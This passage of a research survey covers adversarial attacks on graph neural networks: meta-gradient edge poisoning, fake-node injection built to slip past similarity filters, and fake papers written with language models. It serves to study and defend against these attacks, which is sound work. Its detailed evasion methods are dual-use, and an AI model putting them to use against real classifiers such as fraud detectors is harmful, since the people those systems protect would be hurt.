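On Cora-ML, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* compares a poisoned GCN with a neural network that doesn't use the graph. It tests attacks that change up to 15% of edges, but scores robustness only up to the point where the two models are equally accurate. That point falls in the lower part of the range, so the GCN seems to lose its lead well before 15%. Poisoning a citation graph can therefore plausibly erase a GCN's advantage over a model that ignores the links, but how many edges the attacker must change depends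 on how much the links helped before the attack.

### Cheaper gradients and larger graphs

The simplest way to save computation is to retrain the surrogate after each flip but treat its final weights as constants when computing the gradient. This calculation gave −0.25 in the one-weight example. With 5% changes on Cora-ML, the attack raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 17.2%, while DICE raised it to 18.0%.

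Zügner and Günnemann got better results by adding up the gradients from every training step, again treating the weights as constants. An edge then scores highly if it would have raised the loss throughout training. When they computed these gradients on the labeled nodes, the error rate reached 21.8% on Cora-ML and 31.9% on Citeseer, but only 11.9% on Polblogs. Averaging in the self-training loss raised the error rate on Polblogs to 19.8% but lowered it on Citeseer to 28.6%, almost exactly the rate without an attack. Neither version could reliably replace the full meta-gradient.

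These approximations don't have to store the weights from every training step, but they still need a gradient for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that this limits them to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. On Pubmed, which is about that size, an approximate attack with a 5% budget raised the error rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, while DICE raised it to 15.3%. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) reduces the time and memory further by relaxing the edges to continuous values, but leaves large graphs to future work.

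The limit affects how researchers test defenses. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) calls Metattack computationally infeasible on the arXiv citation graph and uses PR-BCD instead. Geisler and colleagues designed PR-BCD to take gradients through a model with fixed weights, so a defense that does well against it could still fail against an attack that accounts for training.

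### Meta-PGD

Metattack makes its flips one at a time, and an edge that looked best at the start may become a poor choice after later flips. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* introduces Meta-PGD, which combines the meta-gradient with the fractional flips of projected gradient descent. In each round, the attacker trains a model on the graph with its current fractional changes, differentiates through that training, and adjusts all the fractions slightly. The projection and the final random draw of whole flips work much as in Xu and colleagues' attack.

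A flip that gained weight in early rounds can lose it later, so the attacker can undo earlier choices. The number of training runs also depends on the number of rounds, whereas Metattack needs one training run for every flip. But running Metattack once also provides the attack for every smaller budget.

Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack, but it sometimes failed to make progress from an unchanged graph. Starting from a graph that the attacker had already poisoned for another model could help. Training Metattack's surrogate with the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent could weaken the attack.

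A simpler strategy is to compute an evasion attack and let the defender train on the resulting graph. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, meta-gradient attacks almost always do better. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also compares poisoning with evasion.

### Does the meta-gradient choose good edges?

Metattack retrains its surrogate from random weights, so its gradients depend partly on chance. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, and flipping the second edge did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trained only once could easily pick the wrong edge. The paper's attack, AtkSE, reduces this noise by carrying over part of the gradient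 from earlier rounds. For a shortlist of edges, it also samples the gradient at several edge values between 0 and 1, because a flip changes the value from one to the other.

The cross-entropy loss also wastes budget on nodes that are already misclassified, as Geisler and colleagues had found for evasion attacks. If the surrogate gives a node's original class a probability of p, the loss is −log p and its slope has size 1/p, so a node at p = 0.1 gets a weight of 10 in the gradient and a node at p = 0.4 gets only 2.5. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) removes this weight with an attack called GraD, which lowers p itself instead of its logarithm.

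A third criticism is that Metattack makes nearly all its flips at labeled nodes. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, ran it on Citeseer with 10% of nodes labeled and a budget of about 183 flips. On average, 182 flips involved a labeled node and only 0.5 were between two unlabeled nodes, even though about 81% of all node pairs are unlabeled. Ordinary projected gradient descent made about 120 of its flips between unlabeled nodes. The cause is the second term of the meta-gradient. The surrogate learns only from labeled nodes, so edges near them affect its weights most.

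Yoon and colleagues removed much of this bias by holding the surrogate's weights fixed, but the attack then became much weaker. Their attack, Metacon, still trains the surrogate but adds a loss for unlabeled nodes. This loss is lower when the surrogate's predictions for a node are similar in the original graph and a slightly altered copy, and when its predictions for different nodes differ. The table shows a GCN's accuracy, in percent, after each attack changed 5% of edges.

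| Attack | Measured by | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | Liu and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| GraD | Liu and colleagues | 71.4 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 69.5 |
| Metattack | Yoon and colleagues | 76.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| GraD | Yoon and colleagues | 76.8 | 76.1 | 66.4 | 75.1 |
| AtkSE | Yoon and colleagues | 79.5 | 80.6 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| Metacon | Yoon and colleagues | 75.3 | 75.7 | 63.9 | 75.2 |

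In tests by Yoon and colleagues, GraD's advantage nearly disappeared, and AtkSE did worse than the attack it was meant to improve. This may be partly because they used only the largest connected part of each graph, while the GraD experiments in the table used the full datasets. But that can't explain the Polblogs result, because that graph had the same 1,222 nodes in both papers. The data splits also differed, and each group was comparing its own new attack with older ones.

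Even by its developers' measurements, Metacon gained at most two points over Metattack, so attacking the neglected edges between unlabeled nodes apparently added little. All three criticisms describe real defects in Metattack, but improving on the 2019 attack by a wide margin remains difficult.

### Poisoning work from 2025 and 2026

Some newer attacks don't use gradients. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) argue that letting edges take fractional values leads to solutions far from the best ones. They instead use an evolutionary algorithm to search over whole edge flips, keeping and varying the most damaging sets found so far. The algorithm's memory use grows only with the budget, and they report an average accuracy drop about 11% larger than with the best previous attack. For poisoning, however, an exact version of this search would have to train a model on every candidate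 graph, which the meta-gradient avoids.

Other researchers have applied meta-gradient attacks to new kinds of model. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses them against a model that predicts missing links. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) poisons LLaGA, a system that converts nodes and their surroundings into input for a language model. The attacker alters the graph with Nettack or Metattack, and the defender then retrains the component that does the conversion.

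*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) concentrates on edges because earlier work found that poisoning them is more effective than poisoning features. Zügner and Günnemann's results on Citeseer fit this finding. With 10% changes, Metattack caused a 38.6% error rate when it could only flip edges and 37.2% when it could also change words. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a word change does less damage than an edge flip but uses as much of the budget.

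An attacker can also change some of the training labels instead of the graph. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can change k labels, and splits the attack into choosing which nodes to relabel and which wrong label to give each. Its defense simulates this attacker during training, starting with the k nodes whose labels look most inconsistent. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction.

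## What can an attacker achieve by adding fake nodes?

Most of the attacks so far flip edges between existing nodes. On a social network, that means creating or removing a link between two other people's accounts, so the attacker has to hijack one of them. A fraudster can much more easily open new accounts and link them to real ones. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the natural way to attack a citation graph is to upload fake papers. A fake paper can cite any real one, and a GCN on Cora treats a citation as a link in both directions, so the fake paper's features enter the real paper's average. Researchers call adding fake nodes in this way a graph injection attack.

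### What an injected node may look like

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write the altered graph as the old matrices with extra rows and columns:

A′ = [ A, B ; Bᵀ, O ] and X′ = [ X ; X_fake ]

B holds the links between real and fake nodes, and O holds the links among fake nodes. The attacker can't edit real nodes or the links between them, so A and X don't change. The attacker may add at most Δ fake nodes, each with between 1 and b links. Every feature of a fake node must lie between the smallest and largest values in X.

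The limit on features is loose because it uses one minimum and one maximum for the whole matrix, so a fake node can have the maximum in every feature even if no real node comes close. In the averaging example, where the target and its two neighbors each score +1, an attacker who could link only to existing nodes scoring −2 needed two of them. If the limits allow a fake node scoring −4, one is enough, since the average becomes (3 − 4) / 4 = −1/4.

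A GCN gives more weight to neighbors with few links, and a fake node can have just one. If a real paper has three citation links and a fake paper cites only that paper, the fake paper's features get a weight of 1/√10, or about 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the real paper's own features. A fake paper that cites 20 papers reaches more targets, but the weight of its features for this paper drops to about 0.10.

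Zheng and colleagues published the Graph Robustness Benchmark, an early test bed for these attacks, in 2021. Chen and colleagues adopt its rules, under which the fake nodes appear only at test time and the attacker can see the graph and the training labels but not the model. Ngo and colleagues object that this benchmark mainly covers global evasion attacks and leaves out targeted attacks, poisoning, and the difference between homophilic and heterophilic graphs. Their own benchmark covers all three, but none of its attacks adds fake nodes.

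### Choosing the links and the features

NIPA (Sun and colleagues, 2020) is a poisoning attack, so the attacker can also give the fake nodes misleading labels. According to *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), it uses reinforcement learning to choose the links and labels one after another, which takes too much computation for large graphs. Lei and colleagues say that NIPA bases the fake nodes' features on statistics and doesn't optimize them. This makes the nodes harder to notice but weakens the attack.

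TDGIA, published by Zou and colleagues in 2021, is an evasion attack that does optimize the features. It first looks for the real nodes where a new link would have the most effect and attaches the fake nodes there. Then it adjusts the fake nodes' features to raise the loss of a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues' variant, ATDGIA, chooses where to attach by giving each real node the score

s = (1 − p) · ( 0.9 / √(b·d) + 0.1 / d )

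where p is the surrogate's probability for the node's class, d is the node's degree and b is the maximum number of links per fake node. The score drops to zero once the surrogate misclassifies the node. If b is 20, the second factor is about 0.126 for a node of degree 4 and 0.021 for a node of degree 100. The first factor is four times as large at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.9. The attack therefore concentrates on poorly connected nodes that the surrogate is unsure about.

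G2A2C, from Ju and colleagues in 2023, needs neither a surrogate nor gradients. Like NIPA, it uses reinforcement learning, but it attacks a model that is already trained and learns by querying it repeatedly. Kohli and Sikdar compared it with TDGIA on Cora, against a linear version of the GCN. With 27 fake nodes, 1% of the graph, G2A2C lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and TDGIA by 1.5. With 270 fake nodes, G2A2C lowered it by 19.7 points and TDGIA by 29.5. G2A2C normally sets a number of fake nodes for each target, but Kohli and Sikdar set one limit for the whole graph instead, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They also ran it only five times, compared with ten for the other attacks, because it was so slow.

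### More harmful than editing edges, but easier to filter out

Chen and colleagues prove that adding fake nodes can do at least as much harm as editing the existing graph, with an equal or smaller budget. The proof assumes a linear model with fixed weights, a graph without isolated nodes, budgets far smaller than the number of nodes, and attackers who make the best possible changes in both cases.

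The main step is to imitate an added edge. Suppose one attacker links the target u to a node v. A second attacker can instead inject a fake node w and link it to both. In a model with one layer, w has the same effect on u as the direct link if its features are

X_w = √3 / √(d_v + 1) · X_v

where d_v is the degree of v before the attack, counting its link to itself. The √3 comes from w's own degree of 3. If v has ten neighbors, d_v is 11 and w gets v's features at half strength. The attacker can then raise them to full strength, which doubles the effect on u, or look for features that do even more damage. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to more layers, and to attackers who delete edges or change features.

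The budgets in this theorem are not quite comparable, because a fake node with two links counts as one change, the same as a single flipped edge. In practice, adding the fake node could still be easier for an attacker than flipping the edge.

Letting the attacker choose features freely also makes the fake nodes conspicuous. To push the target node u out of its class, the attacker moves the features of the fake node w away from those that support this class, which are largely u's own features. Chen and colleagues show that the similarity between u and w never rises during projected gradient descent and can become negative. A defender can then delete every link between nodes whose features are too dissimilar, as the GNNGuard defense does.

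They also prove that such a filter can reverse the ranking, so that injection does no more harm than the edge additions it imitates. The filter removes any link whose two nodes are no more similar than the least similar pair of linked nodes in the clean graph. This result needs much stronger assumptions, namely that the attacker builds the fake nodes by the method above and that each real node's features determine its class exactly. With three classes, for example, every node in the first class would have the features (1, −1/2, −1/2). The words in a real paper are a much weaker clue to its subfield, so the case for filters depends more on experiments.

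To get past the filter, Chen and colleagues add a homophily term to the attacker's loss and call the result the harmonious adversarial objective, or HAO:

L_HAO = L_atk − λ · (average of h over the fake nodes)

Here h is the cosine similarity between a node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbors' features, and λ sets how much this similarity counts. L_atk falls as the model makes more mistakes. The attacker minimizes the whole expression, so he now searches for features that mislead the model but still resemble those of the nodes he links to.

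The experiments covered 38 defense models and six datasets. The table shows the percentage accuracy on Cora of the most accurate defense of each kind. The filters remove or weaken links between dissimilar nodes, and the hardened models use adversarial training and layer normalization (which rescales each node's numbers between layers). AGIA, another attack by Chen and colleagues, uses gradients to choose links.

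| Attack | Filters, without HAO | Filters, with HAO | Hardened models, without HAO | Hardened models, with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | – | 87.3 | – |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 57.0 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| AGIA | 83.4 | 47.2 | 85.8 | 75.3 |
| ATDGIA | 83.1 | 42.2 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Even a simple filter stopped nearly all the damage when the attack left out the homophily term, but when the term was included, the best filter did worse than the 61.8% reached by a neural network that ignores the graph. Good results against ordinary injection attacks are therefore weak evidence that a filter is robust, and the same is true of other published defenses. The hardened models did much better, losing between 8 and 12 points.

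Averaged over all defense models, the homophily term helped much less, because it weakens the attack on models without a filter, where the attacker has no reason to make his nodes resemble their neighbors. TDGIA lowered average accuracy on Cora to 66.9% without the term and 65.2% with it. Across the attacks and datasets that Chen and colleagues averaged, the gain ranged from zero to 10 points. Chen and colleagues expected the term to suit homophilic graphs and were surprised that it also helped on heterophilic ones.

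### Fake papers need readable text

The attacks above choose a fake node's features directly. But someone who uploads a fake paper or writes a fake post supplies text, which the defender's software turns into features, and there may be no readable text that produces the features the attacker wants. Some language models convert text into vectors called embeddings, which often have length 1 and so lie on the surface of a sphere. Lei and colleagues argue that embeddings of readable text cover only a small part of that sphere. The usual limits on features are looser and allow any vector in a box around the sphere.

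Lei and colleagues first optimized embeddings on the sphere and then converted them to text with Vec2Text, a program that reconstructs text from an embedding. On Cora, a GCN classified 87.2% of the test papers correctly without an attack and 31.1% when the strongest attack injected its vectors directly. After the conversion to text and back, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the intended ones, and the best attack lowered accuracy only to 71.4%. Adding HAO kept the vectors closer to those of real papers, which raised the similarity to 0.67 and lowered accuracy to 65.8%, but the text was still incoherent.

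They also asked GPT-3.5 to write misleading papers that differed from their neighbors, covered unrelated subjects such as sports, or mixed several subfields. The text was readable, but the attacks were much weaker. At worst, the GCN's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 80.8% on Cora, from 75.9% to 70.8% on Citeseer and from 87.9% to 75.4% on Pubmed.

Their most successful attack assumes that the defender represents each text as a bag of words, a list of 500 words with a 1 for each word that appears and a 0 for each that doesn't. The attacker uses gradients to choose the most damaging words and has a language model write a text that contains them. If the language model is open, the attacker can also block the words that should not appear. The attacker then asks the model to correct the text until it contains as many of the chosen words as possible. On Cora, this lowered the GCN's accuracy from 86.5%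 to about 48%.

A similarity filter would not constrain this attacker much. If the target paper contains k words from the list and the fake paper m, and the filter requires a cosine similarity above c, the fake paper can include up to

m − c·√(m·k)

words that point to other classes, rounded down. With m and k both 25 and c at 0.1, the fake paper needs to share only three words with the target and can use the other 22 to mislead the model.

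Adding more words makes the attack on the vectors stronger, but the language model then leaves more of them out of the text. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack worked best when it used around 10% of the listed words. This limit depends on the language models used, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and more capable models could probably include more words.

A more lasting problem is that the attacker doesn't know how the defender will process the text. When Lei and colleagues replaced the bag of words with a language model's embeddings, the same fake papers left the GCN with about 78% accuracy.

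The defender can also replace the GCN with a language model that classifies each paper. With the text of neighboring papers in the prompt but no labeled examples, the language model classified 78.6% of Cora's papers correctly on the clean graph and 74.8% under attack. On Pubmed, it reached 89.8% using only each paper's own text, so fake neighbors couldn't affect its predictions. Switching to the language model didn't reduce clean-graph accuracy on Pubmed. On Cora, it lowered clean-graph accuracy by more than eight points, and the loss was larger when the model ignored neighbors.

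### Injecting nodes after a single query

Kohli and Sikdar study an attacker who sees only the model's final output for each node, such as its class scores. Their attack, PEA, needs a single query and no surrogate, gradients or training. The fake nodes have zeros for features, so they contribute no information of their own and work as relays. If two real nodes both link to the same fake node, they are two steps apart, and a two-layer model mixes their features. In a linear model, leaving aside the effect of the new links on the nodes' degrees, the outputs change by

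Z′ − Z = B · Bᵀ · X · W

where B again holds the links between real and fake nodes, which can now have any weight.

For a given sum of squared weights, the change is largest when every column of B is a multiple of one vector, the dominant eigenvector of (XW)(XW)ᵀ. This vector has one entry per real node, and the entry is large if the node's scores fit the strongest pattern in scores across all nodes. An attacker who can't see X or W uses the model's outputs Z in place of XW. The attacker flips the vector's sign if most of its entries are negative, then sets the remaining negative entries to zero. The table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced the linear GCN's accuracy on Cora, which started at 86.9%.

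| Attack | 27 fake nodes | 135 fake nodes | 270 fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 1.5 | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| ATDGIA | 2.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| Random link weights | 0.9 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| PEA | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 |

PEA did the most damage of any attack with 135 or more fake nodes and the least with 27. Random weights did nearly as much damage as PEA and beat both optimized attacks at the larger node counts, so most of PEA's damage can't come from the eigenvector.

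The fractional weights may explain much of it. With 135 fake nodes, the budget would allow about 660 ordinary links. But it limits the sum of the squared weights, so an attacker can add more total weight with many weak links than with a few strong ones. Spread evenly over all 365,580 possible links, the budget allows a weight of about 0.04 each, or more than 15,000 in total. A friendship or citation can't have a weight of 0.04, and a defender could reject any link that isn't 0 or 1. Kohli and Sikdar recommend checks of this kind. They also describe a version of PEA with whole links, but test it on predicting properties of molecules, not on classifying nodes.

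The damage also depends on other parts of the defender's system. GraphSAGE, which divides by the total weight of a node's links, lost only 3.1 points to 135 fake nodes with zero features, but 54.5 points when the fake nodes had random features. A filter that removed links between papers with few words in common limited the linear GCN's loss to 0.4 points with 135 fake nodes, but it also lowered the score on the clean graph by 3.4 points.

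Fractional weights are normal in traffic forecasting, where they reflect the distances between points on the road network. Kohli and Sikdar also tested PEA on this task, and simpler attacks often did more damage. On a network of 325 nodes, the average forecast error was 1.79 without an attack. At the largest budget, PEA raised it by 0.83, while weights based only on each node's degree raised it by 1.12. On a network of 1,026 nodes, PEA raised the error by 2.3 and random weights raised it by 5.2.

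## When is a change to a graph unnoticeable, and when does it change the right answer?

An attack is supposed to make only small changes to a graph. "Small" can mean that an observer would not detect the tampering, or that the original label is still correct, so a model that changes its prediction has made a mistake. A change can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A reader may notice if an attacker adds the word "chemical" to a paper on probabilistic models, but the paper's subject is still the same. If an attacker replaces all of an account's friends with the same number of new ones, the network's statistics may look normal, but the links now describe a different kind of user.

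### Nettack's test for links

Zügner and colleagues observe that two networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart. In many real networks, the degrees roughly follow a power law, meaning that the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α), so most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Their attack, Nettack, permits an edge flip only if a single power law fits the degrees before and after the attack almost as well as two separate ones.

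Nettack first estimates the exponent α from the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum d_min:

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) )

It then computes the log-likelihood of the degrees. For a continuous power law, this is

ℓ = n·log(α − 1) + n·(α − 1)·log d_min − α·Σ log dᵢ

The version printed in the Nettack paper has a plus sign before the last sum, which can't be right because it would make high degrees more likely than low ones. It also has α in the first two terms, where this definition of the exponent needs α − 1.

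Nettack computes ℓ for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the degrees of both pooled together. The test statistic is

Λ = 2·( ℓ_original + ℓ_altered − ℓ_pooled )

and Nettack permits the flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004. A conventional test at the 5% level would use a threshold of 3.84. With 0.004, two independent samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose this threshold to imitate a suspicious observer, who would rather investigate many clean graphs than miss a manipulated one.

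The test is less strict than this suggests, because the altered graph is not an independent sample. It is a copy of the original with a few edits, so Λ starts at zero. If n stays the same and the edits are few, then

Λ ≈ (α − 1)²·δ² / (2n)

where δ is the total change in the logarithms of the degrees. Suppose α is 2 and an attacker links a target of degree 3 to five nodes of degree 2. The target's degree rises to 8 and the others' to 3, so δ is about 3.0. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, Λ would reach 0.0045, and the test would block the fifth link. In a graph of 100,000 nodes, Λ would be only 0.000045, and the attacker could do the same to nine targets before reaching the threshold. On a large graph, the test therefore hardly restricts an attack on a single node.

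The test is stricter for an attacker who adds a fixed percentage of edges, because δ then grows in proportion to n. But the attacker can offset additions with deletions, because Λ depends on the degrees only through n and the sum of their logarithms. Two graphs that match on both have Λ = 0, even if their degree distributions differ in other ways.

### Nettack's test for words

A word can be common in a collection of papers and still look out of place in one of them. For changes to features, Zügner and colleagues therefore check which words have appeared together before. They build a second graph in which the words are nodes, and link two words if at least one paper contains both. A random walker starts at one of the paper's original words and takes one step. The probability of arriving at a new word i is

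p(i) = (1/|S|) · Σ 1/dⱼ

where S is the set of the paper's original words and dⱼ is the number of other words that word j has appeared with. The sum covers only the words in S that have appeared with i. Nettack permits the new word if p(i) is more than half of what it would be if i had appeared with every word in S. Removing a word is always allowed, because it creates no new combination.

For example, suppose a paper contains only the words "bayesian", which has appeared with 10 other words, and "results", which has appeared with 1,000. The threshold is about 0.025. A new word that has appeared only with "bayesian" scores 0.05 and passes, while one that has appeared only with "results" scores 0.0005 and fails. Distinctive words therefore count for much more than common ones. Two words need to have appeared together only once to count as linked, because the test ignores how often they occur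 together.

The test made the changes look more natural. Without it, the words Nettack changed most often in neural-network papers included "david", which had never appeared in that class. With it, they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which had appeared there at least 25 times. But these words also suggest a paper on probabilistic models, a separate class in this dataset. A paper that gains enough of them may belong in that class, so a change that is harder to notice can be more likely to alter the correct label.

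### What the tests miss

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, show that an attacker can rewire a graph completely without changing any node's degree. The attacker replaces two links, i–j and u–v, with i–v and u–j. If i and j belong to one class and u and v to another, this turns two links within classes into two links between classes. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one while Λ stays at zero. Each swap takes four edge flips, so an attacker with a small budget can't make many. Still, the example shows that an attack can preserve the degree distribution without preserving the information the links give about the classes. Gosch and colleagues also point out that not all real graphs follow a power law.

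Other measures can also miss changes to a graph. Li and colleagues, who developed the SGA attack, proposed measuring the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links. Assortativity doesn't change if the swapped links join nodes of matching degrees. The attacks they tested changed it by a few percentage points at most, and by less than 1% on Cora and Pubmed, so a limit on this change would have to be very tight to stop them. The similarity between a node and its neighbors, which helps to expose fake nodes, barely changes when an attacker only flips edges.

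A change that passes Nettack's tests can still be detected. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) derive from Nettack's scoring formula that the attack tends to link the target to nodes that have few connections or share neighbors with the target. They trained a random forest to recognize attacked nodes from 17 properties of the graph around them. Using only the most informative property, it was more than 75% accurate for Nettack, around 90% for Metattack and as much as 98% for GradArgmax. Such a detector learns from examples of attacks, so it may miss new kinds. At 75% accuracy, it could also raise many false alarms on a network where few nodes have been attacked.

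Some researchers leave out such tests. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* limits only the number of changed edges because it aims to find the strongest possible attack. This avoids having to imitate a human observer, but an attack still counts as a success only if the original label remains correct after the change.

### When the correct label changes

People can judge whether an altered image still shows the same thing. For graphs, Gosch and colleagues replace that judgment with a calculation, using synthetic graphs for which they can work out the best answer. In their main experiments, they create 1,000 nodes and assign each to one of two classes by a coin flip. Each node gets 21 features, drawn at random around the average for its class. They link two nodes of the same class with a probability of 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with a probability of 0.15%. On average,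 this gives a node about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it, almost the same as in Cora.

Since these probabilities are known, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each class for a newly added node. No classifier is more accurate on average than one that always picks the more probable class. Gosch and colleagues treat this class as the correct label, so an edit changes the correct label when it makes the other class more probable.

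The calculation is simplest with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The features and each link contribute separately, and the contributions add up. If links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes, each same-class neighbor adds ln 4, or about 1.39, and each other-class neighbor subtracts the same amount. (The missing links have almost no effect here.) Suppose a target has three same-class neighbors and its features add 1. Its log-odds are

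3·ln 4 + 1 ≈ 5.16

so its original class is about 170 times as likely as the other. After an attacker links it to four nodes of the other class, they are

3·ln 4 + 1 − 4·ln 4 ≈ −0.39

and the other class is now more likely. A model that changes its prediction at this point is right to do so. Yet the attacker has made only four changes, and Nettack's budget of the target's degree plus two would allow five. Deleting a same-class link lowers the log-odds by the same amount as adding an other-class link, so deleting the three original links and adding one new one has the same result.

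If the attacker spends this whole budget on links to the other class, those links outnumber the same-class links by at least two, whatever the target's degree. In the example, the original label then remains correct only if the features alone favor it by more than 16 to 1. The table shows how often added links changed the correct label in Gosch and colleagues' graphs. The rows differ in how informative the graphs' features are, measured by the accuracy of the best classifier that doesn't use links. All figures are percentages.

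| Accuracy from features alone | 1 added link | 3 added links | As many as the degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.0 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 68.4 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 83.4 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 92.6 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 99.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The problem is worst when the model depends most on links, which is also when attacks on links are most interesting. It casts some doubt on Nettack's near-total success with this budget in 2018. In tests on the surrogate model, however, Zügner and colleagues needed only about three changes on average to flip a prediction. So many of the predictions probably flipped while the original label was still correct, but we can't tell how many from the accuracy at the full budget.

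### Over-robustness

A model can also fail to change its prediction when it should. If the target's correct label changes with the fourth added link, a model that changes its prediction after two links is vulnerable to an adversarial example. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it still keeps the original prediction after the fourth link. Over-robustness improves a model's score on the usual measures of robustness. A model that gives every node the same class would get a perfect score, because no attack can change its predictions.

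Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness by counting the changes a model withstands, relative to each node's degree, and calculating what share came after the correct label had changed. If a model withstands five added links but the original label stays correct for only the first three, 40% of its apparent robustness is over-robustness. The table gives this percentage for graphs where features alone allow 59% accuracy, with a budget equal to the target's degree. Label propagation is a simple method that spreads the known labels along the links.

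| Model | Links to similar nodes | Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that ignores links | 35.6 | 26.4 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 11.4 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 3.6 |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7 | 5.4 |

The attack in the middle column links the target to the other-class nodes whose features are most like its own. These new neighbors affect the correct label only through their classes. But a GCN uses their features and not their labels, so neighbors that resemble the target hardly change the GCN's prediction. This is why adding label propagation helps. It also raised the GCN's accuracy on these graphs from 71.5% to 86.1%, where the best possible was 90.3%. In these experiments, the labels of all the target's possible neighbors were known, so the benefit may be smaller on a graph like Cora, where researchers often use only 140 labels.

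Over-robustness matters less when the attack is strong. On graphs with more informative features (83.4% accuracy without links), it made up 14.1% of the GCN's robustness to links with similar nodes but 0.8% of its robustness to Nettack. Nettack usually fooled the GCN before the correct label changed, so adversarial examples are a real problem on these graphs too. Under strong attacks, the models also ranked in the same order whether or not Gosch and colleagues accounted for changes in the correct label, but under weak attacks the ranking could change considerably.

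Nettack's degree test did not solve the problem. When Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiment on synthetic graphs that follow a power law, they measured almost the same over-robustness with and without the test.

They also prove that a model for classifying a new node can be robust in both senses without losing accuracy. This follows largely from the definitions, since the most accurate classifier also defines when a label has changed, so it can't be wrong about that. The proof assumes that training can find this classifier. It doesn't show that a GCN can represent it, and the GCN's 71.5% accuracy was far below the optimum.

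### Whose label is correct?

Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on what "correct" means. In the synthetic graphs, a node gets its class before it gets any links, so an attacker's new links change which class is more likely given the graph but not the class itself. If most genuine nodes with the same features and links belong to the other class, a model that keeps its original prediction will get those nodes wrong.

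This is a good standard if the links reflect what a node is really like. When someone takes over an honest account and starts linking it to spam accounts, the detector should change its answer. Gosch and colleagues have this case in mind when they suggest label propagation as a defense. But the detector should still flag a fraudster who links his account to honest users, even if most accounts with such links are honest. To do so, it would need evidence that is harder to fake than the links. So measuring over-robustness can't settle how a fraud detector should behave.

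### Real graphs and budgets for each node

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for a real graph, so Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness there directly. Instead, they linked target nodes in the citation graph Cora-ML to similar nodes of another class and counted how many links it took to change a GCN's prediction. Half of the targets that started with one link withstood more than ten new ones. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most stable predictions are over-robust. This is plausible, but they chose new neighbors that are hard for a GCN to distinguish from the target. The words of a real paper may also be strong enough evidence of its class to outweigh ten misleading citations.

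The synthetic results still strengthen the case for limiting changes at each node, since a few can be enough to change its correct label. Tying the limit to the node's degree helps but doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct. Suppose a target has five links, three within its class and two outside it, and its features again add 1. Its log-odds are ln 4 + 1, or about 2.39, and two changes are enough to make them negative. The correct label depends on the surplus of same-class links and the strength of the features. An evaluator could calculate the surplus from the true labels and set a separate limit for each target, but would still have to estimate how much the features count.

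Attacks that succeed with small budgets are therefore better evidence of real errors. PR-BCD, for example, had a 92% success rate against a GCN on the arXiv citation graph with a budget of a quarter of each target's links. The average node in that graph has 13.7 links, about nine of them within its class, so its budget would be three changes. Even if all three changes added links to other classes, most of the node's links would still be within its class. Some targets have fewer links or more mixed neighbors, but changes to the correct label are unlikely to explain most of the successes.

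## Do published graph defenses hold against an attacker who knows them?

Researchers usually test a new defense with edges chosen to fool an ordinary GCN. The defense may remove those edges but let through others that do as much damage. An adaptive attacker knows the whole defense, including its trained weights, and searches for edges that get past it.

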